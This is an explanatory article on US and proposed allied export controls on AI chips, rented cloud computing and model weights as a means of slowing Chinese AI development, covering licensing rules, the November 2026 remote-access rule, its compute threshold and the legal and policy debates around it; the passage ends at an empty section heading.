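# Multilateral Export Embargoes on Cloud Computing, Robotics and Machine Learning to Slow Chinese AI

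## What an export embargo does and why these technologies are proposed for one

An export control is a law that requires a firm to get a government licence before it sends listed goods, software or know-how to a given country or user, or for a given use. An embargo is an export control under which the government normally refuses the licence. Under the proposed multilateral AI embargo, the United States and its allies would jointly deny China rented computing power, machine-learning technology and advanced robots, in addition to the advanced chips that Washington already restricts. The purpose is to slow the development of Chinese AI.

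No such joint embargo exists as of December 2026. The United States has its own controls, mostly on chips and the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands have adopted similar rules for some of those machines. Older agreements among supplier countries, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, cover a range of goods with both civilian and military uses. Whether the allies should go further, and whether Washington should force them to, is in dispute.

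### How an export control works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS publishes a Commerce Control List, on which every entry has a classification number, a description and a reason for control, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains. USPS's *BIS Export License Requirements*, written for people who post parcels abroad, lists the steps in order: find the item on the list, check it against BIS's chart of countries for the destination, see whether a licence exception (a standing permission with conditions attached) applies, and only then apply for a licence.

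Licensing also depends on the buyer and the intended use. The EAR cover nearly all goods of American origin, including those not on the list, and BIS may refuse a licence for an unlisted good meant for military use or for an organisation engaged in weapons proliferation. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms and people whose activities it considers contrary to American security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them.

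Only 0.4 per cent of American exports by value needed a licence in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS has nine days to grant an application, deny it, return it or pass it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review it, and a department that makes no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. Departments that disagree can take the case through three levels of committee and finally to the President. BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods in 2019, approved about 85 per cent of them and denied just over 1 per cent. The denial rate is a poor measure of how strict the system is, because firms learn which customers BIS would refuse and do not apply to sell to them.

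The outcome of a licence application therefore depends heavily on the presumption with which officials start. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they have a reason to refuse, and a presumption of denial reverses this. The chip rules of October 2023, summarised in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), applied different presumptions to the same chip depending on the buyer. An application to send an advanced chip to a Vietnamese company enjoyed a presumption of approval. An application to send it to a company in China met a presumption of denial, because China belongs to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under an American arms embargo. The presumption of denial also applied to the Vietnamese branch of a Chinese company, because the rule considered the location of the buyer's headquarters as well as the chip's destination.

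In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for some AI chips bound for China or Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the measure of computing power in American rules) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The buyer must run know-your-customer checks so that no forbidden party uses the chips over a network. The presumption of denial still applies if a Chinese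 company wants the same chips for a data centre outside China.

The administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data released by a House of Representatives committee and reported in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. So the United States still controls exports of chips of this class but no longer embargoes them.

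### Acting alone and acting together

A unilateral export control is one that a single country imposes by itself. If the target can buy the same technology elsewhere, the country imposing the control loses sales without preventing any harm. A plurilateral control is an agreement among a small group of supplier countries. If they are the only suppliers, they can cut off the target for as long as none of them breaks the agreement to win its business. A multilateral control operates through a standing regime of many countries. It can cover far more suppliers, but a larger group takes longer to agree on restrictions, and the regime may have no means of making members comply.

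The United States, Japan and the Netherlands control exports of chipmaking machines. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a larger export-control group, with 42 members, but it has no power to block a member's sale. The United States also uses extraterritorial controls, under which it claims authority over sales that foreign firms make from foreign soil. In 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied one to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and required licences even from foreign firms that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for it.

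Officials use the term "foreign availability" for the target's ability to buy an equivalent from a supplier outside the embargo. Congress has told the government to take it into account since 1969. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an item qualifies if a comparable one is actually available from a non-American source in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. An exporter who can show this has grounds to appeal against a refusal.

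### What the three technologies contribute to AI

AI developers need compute, the processing power that trains and runs their models. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that because China is strong in data, manufacturing and skilled people, compute is one of the few inputs that are both scarce and open to control. It attributes 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 to American firms, chiefly Nvidia.

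Cloud computing means renting computing power. A developer pays a data centre, sends it data and instructions over a network, and gets the results back without receiving a chip. For a company that cannot buy the best chips, this remote access is the obvious substitute. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* quotes Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, likening the future of computing power to electricity, which people buy without caring where the power station is. The quotation appears in an account of China's own national computing network, but the comparison applies equally to a data centre abroad.

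Nearly all current AI is built with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. An embargo on machine learning could cover the software developers use to build models, the finished models, and the knowledge of how to train them well. MERICS notes that Chinese developers still rely on American software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and judges that losing access to the global research community would hurt them much more than losing foreign capital.

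Robotics is less closely tied to AI development. Robots mainly use AI, and they contribute to its development only indirectly, by gathering data as they move and handle objects and by automating factories and laboratories. An embargo on robots would therefore affect what China can do with its AI more than how fast its models improve.

The three also differ in how easily governments can stop them at a border. The extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips, is at the easy end. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes these machines, and nobody smuggles them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) notes that one weighs 165 tons and that each costs more than $100 million. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked a sale to China's leading chipmaker, which would otherwise have received its first machine in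 2019.

Selling a service sends nothing across the border that a customs officer could inspect. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's longstanding advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user. The investor Stephen Wu told The Straits Times, for *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, that a chip could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips once China could no longer buy them. BIS responded in November 2026 with a rule on remote access.

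The law treats sending a file abroad as an export, but files are hard to control in practice. The International Trade Administration, which advises American exporters, warns that even e-mailing software may need a licence. The law also covers the deemed export, in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. About 44 per cent of the deemed-export licences that BIS reviewed in 2019 concerned Chinese nationals. But a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are a file that a thief can copy while the owner still has the original. If the developer has published them as an open-weight model, which anyone may download, a licence requirement cannot recover them. Know-how also spreads through people and published papers, and the EAR does not cover the results of fundamental research.

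### The notice of November 2018

The idea of controlling these technologies as a group goes back to *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, a short document that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 19 November 2018. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress had passed that August, required the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. BIS began by asking for public comments within 30 days.

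The notice lists fourteen categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018), a law firm's summary, notes that they largely match those in a 2018 report on China by DIUx, a Pentagon technology office. The category "artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning technology" has eleven examples, including neural networks and deep learning, reinforcement learning, computer vision, natural language processing, AI chipsets and "AI cloud technologies", which BIS left undefined. Robotics is a separate category, and it does not list ordinary factory robots. Its six examples are micro-drones and micro-robots, swarming technology, self-assembling robots, molecular robotics, "robot compliers" (devices that let a robot's grip give a little on contact) and "smart dust" (tiny networked sensors).

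Read literally, the list would have covered a travel phrase app and a chess program, because BIS gave machine translation as an example of language processing and game playing as an example of planning. BIS was not proposing to control everything on the list. It called the categories "representative" and asked how to define an emerging technology, which technologies within each category mattered for security, how far other countries had developed them, and how controls would affect American leadership. It also said it did not seek to extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research.

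Once the government identified a technology, the statute required a licence at least for exports to countries under an American embargo. An arms embargo counted, so this minimum covered China. The statute also required officials to weigh, before acting, how far foreign countries were developing the technology themselves, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would effectively limit its spread.

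Little of the list became law. Industry groups urged BIS to write narrow rules, and by late 2019 the press reported that it would control individual products rather than broad categories. The Congressional Research Service's June 2021 tally of the controls confirms this. The entry nearest to machine learning was software specially designed to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery, which BIS controlled in January 2020. Most of the others, such as certain microwave transistors, digital forensics tools and sub-orbital craft, were items that members of multilateral regimes had already agreed to control. No entry covered rented computing power or robots. Some members of Congress complained of the slow pace.

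### Chip controls since October 2022

The United States chose narrower but much stricter controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them, and items for Chinese supercomputers, in a rule later amended by its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Officials targeted AI through its hardware because they had seen that larger training runs produced better models. Japan and the Netherlands soon imposed similar controls on chipmaking tools. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just below the American limits, with slower links between them. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits to cover the new versions, and Nvidia then released the H20, which was weaker again. In 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, along with more tools and 140 more Chinese entities. CSIS's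 *Where the Chips Fall* describes the controls as moving from chips to tools to the components of tools. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS required a licence for the H20, then approved its sale in August 2025 on condition that the government received 15 per cent of the proceeds. President Trump allowed the sale of the stronger H200 a few months later. In November 2026, amid a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips, BIS added licence requirements for five countries outside China that it regards as diversion risks, meaning that chips lawfully exported there may go on to forbidden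 users.

### Reasons for slowing China, and doubts

American officials say their main concern is China's military capability. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to put commercial advances in chips and AI to military use, so technology sold to a private Chinese firm may end up serving the army. Supporters of controls want to prevent such sales from improving China's weapons and intelligence capabilities.

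They also want to keep a commercial and strategic lead. According to the Congressional Research Service, the aims of the chip controls include preserving American leadership in advanced chips, computing and AI, and slowing competing Chinese capabilities. On this view, AI will shape economic and political power for decades, and the United States should stay ahead even where no weapon is involved.

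Another reason for an embargo is to buy time to make AI safe, an argument that comes less from governments than from people who worry about the technology itself. If powerful AI systems may be dangerous and the methods for controlling them are immature, a larger lead would let the leading developers slow down and work on safety without a rival overtaking them. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in the last days of the Biden administration, goes through the chip rules with their possible effect on AI safety in mind.

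Opponents doubt that an embargo will work. The American Action Forum favours well-designed controls, but concludes that controls can only slow China, not stop it, because of smuggling, looser rules in allied countries, purchases through subsidiaries and China's ability to build strong models with less compute.

Others think such restrictions do too much harm to American industry. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025), from a technology-policy institute in Washington, agrees that advanced chips should be kept out of Chinese military systems, but warns that sweeping restrictions cut American firms off from the world market and make room for Chinese competitors. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* adds that lost sales may shrink the research budgets that sustain the American lead.

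The remaining concern is that an embargo would make conflict, or a race, worse. Restrictions have already accelerated Chinese investment in domestic substitutes, according to the Asia Society, and critics fear that each new one will persuade both governments that they are in a contest they must win. China has also retaliated with its own export controls on gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets. In July 2025 BIS withdrew a licence requirement on chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing the magnets to American firms.

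## How rented computing power can be restricted

From October 2022 the United States barred Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but did not stop them from renting the same chips abroad. BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, recounts this history and adds that BIS treated hosted software in much the same way: a foreign customer could use a program on an American server as long as the customer could not download it.

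BIS narrowed the gap in November 2023, when it began to require licences for companies headquartered in China, wherever they were located. It restated this rule in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. But the regulation covered chips exported "for an entity" of this kind, without specifying whether a chip owned by a Malaysian company and used by a Chinese tenant was "for" the tenant. Many companies assumed that it was not.

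According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, in May 2025 BIS told exporters to treat the training of models for Chinese companies in rented data centres as a red flag, a warning sign they must look into before going ahead. BIS was concerned that the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It did not restrict renting for ordinary commercial purposes.

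By late 2025, Chinese companies were renting large amounts of computing power abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California, which sold the servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat then provided the computing power to INF Tech. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, was using most of about 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips in Japan through a contract worth about $1.2 billion with Datasection, a Japanese data-centre operator. Neither arrangement required chips to enter China, and both appeared to comply with the rules as companies then understood them.

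### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, and BIS is taking public comments until January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" because a presidential order now requires it in place of "artificial intelligence". BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule came days after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned in a scandal over the customer Megaspeed.

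The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips concerned. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad for Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, lists the Nvidia chips that count, from the A100 of 2020 to the current GB300, along with AMD's MI300X and MI325X. Weaker AI chips do not count.

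An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are separate sites whose physical or digital connection lets them share work and copy data as a single pool. Having the same owner does not by itself make two sites linked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

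The test for customers is the one that BIS introduced in 2023. A company falls under the rule if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's are in a D:5 country or Macau, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by registering a subsidiary in Singapore. AnJie Broad points out that a Chinese founder, Chinese staff or a Chinese minority shareholder does not by itself bring a company under the rule, and that Hong Kong companies get no exemption, because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. BIS expects checks to go beyond the headquarters test and cover direct and indirect control as well as ownership, which it says will stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

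The words "to or for" extend the rule to intermediaries. If a Singaporean company rents the chips to train or supply a model for a Chinese company, the Chinese company counts as having access to the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes that suppliers must now look into their customers much more closely. An exporter can find the location of a tenant's head office in public records, but finding out whom the tenant builds models for is much harder.

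Under the EAR, an exporter "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. To show that it lacks such knowledge, a chip supplier must obtain the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to hand them to BIS. If the data centre will not or cannot provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. In the INF Tech case, Aivres would have had to ask Indosat who would use the servers and, on learning that the tenant had its headquarters in Shanghai, apply for a licence.

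Obligations continue after delivery. An operator that buys chips for Japanese customers and later rents them to Chinese ones needs its own licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers shipping without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement. The controls also apply to chips inside a foreign-made machine. The EAR usually exempt foreign products with only a small American component, but BIS has removed that exemption here.

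BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, the exporter must file a report, and a system that generates new content does not qualify. TikTok's ranking of videos could therefore run on rented chips, but a chatbot from the same parent company could not use them above the threshold without a licence. The same chips could run either kind of program, and BIS has not said how anyone could confirm from outside that a cluster does only ranking.

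BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not an embargo, though officials could make it one by refusing every application.

Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. AnJie Broad stresses that a pending application will not be enough. That leaves little time if departments disagree about an application. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which would leave it unable to replace or expand its chips. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises lenders that a licensing problem can reduce both a data centre's revenue and the value of the chips that secure its loan.

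BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use and however small the data centre. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Recipients in the five countries are exempt if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports the buyer, product, TPP and quantity each month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will decide on applications partly by considering how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American system. An American operator in Malaysia can therefore avoid the licence that a Japanese competitor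 there needs, but both need permission to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

### How much computing the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The National Law Review uses 15,832 and calculates that 758 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, exceed the 12 million threshold. The B200 performs 2,250 trillion such operations per second, so its TPP is 36,000 and 334 of them exceed the threshold. Five of Nvidia's large racks, with 72 Blackwell chips each, are also enough.

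The threshold is a limit on speed, whereas the size of a training run is its total number of operations. Twelve million TPP divided by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so they reach only part of their peak speed, and 35 per cent is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, a run of ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, performs about 2 × 10^24 operations.

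BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 that BIS has now formally withdrawn, would have controlled model weights starting at 10^26 training operations, about 49 times as much. A Chinese developer running at the threshold would need some 12 years to do that much work. The table shows the same calculation for the INF Tech and Tencent clusters, using a TPP of 36,000 for every chip.

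| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s (the threshold) | 12 million | 1 | 2.0 × 10^24 | about 12 years |
| INF Tech, Indonesia (2,300 Blackwell chips) | 83 million | 7 | 1.4 × 10^25 | about 21 months |
| Tencent, Japan (15,000 B200s) | 540 million | 45 | 9.2 × 10^25 | about 98 days |

Both deals were well above the threshold. If Tencent used its whole cluster for a single run, it would need little more than three months to train a model of the class that the Biden administration wanted to control. These figures depend on the number format and the efficiency of the run. Developers who train with 8-bit numbers get twice as many operations from the same chip, with no change in its TPP, and a less efficient run would perform correspondingly fewer.

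A cluster just below the threshold is still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same total processing performance as the H100. A cluster of 757 such chips would supply that many chip-hours in about five months. V3 dates from December 2024, and DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments. Even so, a developer content with models of that size could train one abroad without anyone needing a licence.

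The threshold is low by American standards. The 2025 rule would have let a customer in most countries receive more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, without a licence. But the threshold covers only the access that a data centre provides at one time, and BIS set no limit on how long a customer may keep it. A customer can therefore rent 700 H100s for two years without a licence but needs one to rent 1,000 for a week.

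It is also unclear whose use counts towards the threshold. WilmerHale describes BIS as adding up the access that all covered companies receive at a data centre, but AnJie Broad considers it debatable whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. If it applies to each customer, an operator could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 H100s each, rather than only one. Either way, a single developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It could not easily train one large model that way, because pooling the sites would make them linked data centres, but it could run experiments, serve users and generate training data.

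### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over the export, re-export and transfer within a foreign country of goods, software and technology. BIS calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already need a licence to acquire the chips themselves. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS now regards remote access as a form of diversion, with much the same effect as shipping the chips to China.

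But BIS had told companies the opposite since 2009, and it had asked Congress for the missing power. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled items over a network. It passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 but has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the bill, apparently believing it needed a change in the statute, and concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

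Some parts of the rule have a stronger legal basis than others. Requiring a licence for new chips when the seller knows how the buyer will use them is a conventional end-use control, and BIS has imposed many of those. Treating an operator's switch to Chinese customers as a transfer is harder to justify, although the EAR already count a change of use within a foreign country as one. The legal basis is weakest for operators that have always served Chinese companies, because they have neither shipped anything nor changed what they do. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such an operator would be breaking. The penalty of future export restrictions may avoid this problem, since BIS can refuse to license the next shipment without proving that the existing service is illegal.

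BIS also now maintains that its 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters always covered data centres where such an entity was the only or main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. On this reading, the exporters who supplied Tencent's chips in Japan may have needed a licence from the start, because Tencent reportedly had most of the capacity. BIS also treats such cases more strictly than the new rule does, because it has kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want advanced chips in data centres outside China. The National Law Review describes BIS's claim as a retroactive prohibition that will surprise many companies, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deals "significant but contestable".

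A court may never decide whether BIS has exceeded its authority. In the 2018 act Congress exempted most BIS decisions from the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies, and a foreign operator that depends on American chips has little reason to sue the agency that licenses them. The question would probably reach a judge only as a defence in an enforcement case. Even so, an operator that believes BIS has overreached may be slower to give up a good customer.

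### Data centres in the United States

The rule does not mention rentals from data centres inside the United States. The National Law Review notes that it covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and that its preamble refers to data centres outside the United States. A chip shipped from California to a data centre in Virginia never leaves the country, so it needs no export licence from BIS. If the provider then rents it to a company in Shanghai, BIS's old advice on computing services still appears to apply. BIS's 2025 warning about weapons and military intelligence covered providers in any country, but it did not prohibit commercial rentals.

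A Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Osaka could therefore ask an American cloud company for the same number of chips on American soil, and the November rule would not prevent it. American authorities can search or subpoena a data centre in Virginia far more easily than one in Indonesia, which may deter Chinese customers with something to hide, and large American providers have political reasons to refuse them. But neither deterrent is a legal bar. The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap more surely because it would control remote access to chips, even when the chips never leave the United States.

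### Arguments against controlling the cloud

Some people who favour strict controls on chip sales oppose controls on renting because Western governments can learn something about the scale and timing of China's AI projects from rentals. A rented chip stays with its owner, who can see who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long, and can often guess the kind of work from the pattern of use. Governments would lose this information if Chinese developers moved from data centres run by American or friendly companies to data centres in China.

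In the Indonesian and Japanese cases, however, Indosat and Datasection did not have to report on their tenants to Washington, and the public learned of the deals from newspapers. Cloud providers also usually promise not to inspect their customers' work. A licensing system would produce much better information, because applicants would have to identify the customer and the amount of computing power. The loss of intelligence is therefore a serious objection to a complete embargo but a weak one to licensing, at least while BIS approves enough applications that Chinese customers keep applying.

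Another objection is that it is better to let Chinese developers come to depend on foreign data centres, and to save the threat of cutting them off for a crisis, such as a blockade of Taiwan. An operator can end a rental in an afternoon, whereas a government cannot take back a chip once it has allowed the sale. Once the threat is carried out, customers will find other sources and the leverage will be lost. The operators' deadline in February 2027 may end that leverage in peacetime for a modest gain.

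Supporters of the rule can answer that Washington had no clear legal means of ordering a Japanese operator to cut off Tencent until BIS claimed that power in November 2026. Case-by-case licensing also lets officials tighten and relax the restriction as relations change. But while cutting off access in a crisis would stop a customer from training new models on the cluster, the customer could still use its finished ones, because a model trained in Osaka is a file that its owner can copy to Shenzhen. At the rate calculated above, the Tencent cluster could train a very large model in 98 days.

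The remaining objection is that customers who cannot rent Nvidia chips will rent Chinese ones. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would then have more money to improve their products, and Chinese developers would adapt their software to Chinese chips. If Chinese chipmakers already sell everything they can make, extra demand will not produce more chips in the short run, and the overwhelming American share of the world's AI computing capacity suggests that there is little spare Chinese capacity to rent. The objection becomes stronger over several years, since a chipmaker that is sure of its customers can raise money for new factories.

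In the short run, buying chips is a simpler substitute for renting them, because Washington has been approving sales of Nvidia chips to China. If all of the nearly 900,000 chips it had approved by May 2026 were H200s, which have the same TPP as the H100, they would have about 26 times the computing power of the Tencent cluster. China may not have received all of the approved chips. But as long as sales on that scale continue, controls on renting mainly affect where Chinese companies do their computing and which generation of chip they use. The controls would have a much larger effect as part of an embargo that also stopped the sales.

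### What an allied version would need

The United States can restrict a data centre in Osaka because it claims authority over the chips inside for as long as they exist. Its allies have no such claim over chips that they neither designed nor made. To restrict the renting itself, Japan or a European country would need legal power over a computing service, which most export-control law was not written to cover. National control lists largely follow those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which consist of goods, software and technology. The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 also covers "technical assistance", but only where it serves weapons or certain military purposes, and renting out a chip may not count as assistance. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission to provide controlled technology to foreigners, but a customer that rents time on a B200 receives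 the results of its own calculations and learns nothing about how to make the chip.

Malaysia is in a similar position. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American-made AI chips, but this does not affect the chips that Chinese tenants use, because they stay in the country. Its trade minister has since said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. This would help the government find large clusters but would not give it any power over who rents them. Governments in this position could pass a law on remote access, as the House proposed to do for the United States, or attach conditions to something they already license, such as a data centre's land, its electricity supply or a foreign investment in it. Such conditions would be quicker to introduce than a law, but a ministry of energy is poorly placed to judge who is behind a tenant.

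Japanese operators currently have to follow American checks. Datasection's next supplier must ask the company who its customers are and who controls them, and must be ready to show BIS the answers. Commercial information about a Japanese company's clients may thus reach an American agency without passing through any Japanese ministry. Operators may find this hard to reconcile with their duties of confidentiality, and the Japanese government has no say in whether a customer is acceptable. Under a joint system, Japan's trade ministry could approve the operator's checks, and BIS would accept the approval as proof that the supplier had done its duty. This would require Washington to trust the ministry to refuse customers that BIS would refuse.

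The allies would also need common definitions. If Japan treated only companies registered in China as Chinese, while the United States looked at the ultimate parent, Chinese groups would rent through their Tokyo subsidiaries. The allies would also need a common threshold, and would have to share information about customers to enforce it. Otherwise a developer could rent 700 H100s in each of five countries, staying below the limit in each but having 3,500 in total. Licensing decisions are harder to align than definitions, because a government that approves more applications than its neighbours brings its own operators more business.

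Washington would probably have to make concessions as well. Under the November rule, American-owned data centres in Malaysia or Brazil can receive chips without the licence that Japanese or European competitors need. Allies that adopted equivalent controls could reasonably expect the same treatment for their own companies. They could also ask why Datasection should turn away Tencent when the rule does not stop an operator in Virginia from serving it.

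## How AI models and machine-learning know-how can be restricted

An embargo on machine learning could cover five things: a trained model's weights, access to a model that stays on its developer's servers, the answers such a model gives, published research and code, and the know-how of the people who build models. American export law clearly covers weights, but its authority over hosted models is disputed, and it covers almost nothing developers have already published. Since November 2026 the Commerce Control List has had no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models. In June, however, the Commerce Department cut off every foreign user of two American models by sending a private letter to the company that makes them.

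### Model weights

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that model weights fit export law best because they are themselves the technology the government wants to control. Weights are also easy to move. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per number, the whole model would fit on a single hard drive.

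BIS first controlled weights in January 2025, through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS treated the number of training operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's capability. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, so it knows early whether it will need a licence.

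Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3 was among the strongest open-weight models of its day, yet its final training run used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, assuming its chips ran at 35 per cent of their peak speed.

*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, says that BIS planned to require a licence for exports to every destination unless an exception applied. BIS would presume approval for eighteen favoured economies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, and presume denial for all others. The control was therefore close to an embargo on China, but it treated India and Poland in much the same way.

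King & Spalding notes that the control on model weights also applied to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. Since American firms supply nearly all such chips, a French or Japanese developer working at that scale might have needed the US government's permission to send its own model to a third country. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, cloud companies were to ask customers whether they meant to export the models they were training and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

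BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. As with foreign availability, there is no point in withholding a model from a country that can download a better one. But the exemption made the American control depend on which open-weight models others released. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba as now leading the release of open-weight models. If the rule had still applied in 2026, each strong Chinese release would have freed some American closed models from control.

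BIS never enforced entry 4E091. Holland & Knight confirms that the remote-access rule of November 2026 removed it, along with the provision on weights produced abroad. The control was therefore in the regulations for 22 months and prevented no transfers.

If BIS had enforced the control on model weights, it would have changed little in direct dealings with China, because American developers already had strong commercial reasons not to give their best weights to Chinese competitors. It would have mattered more for weights that American companies store in data centres abroad, for which BIS intended to require strict security. A licence requirement does not prevent theft, so keeping weights out of China depends mainly on how well each developer protects its servers. Allies could adopt a similar control fairly easily, since their export lists already cover technology sent abroad electronically.

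### Access to a hosted model

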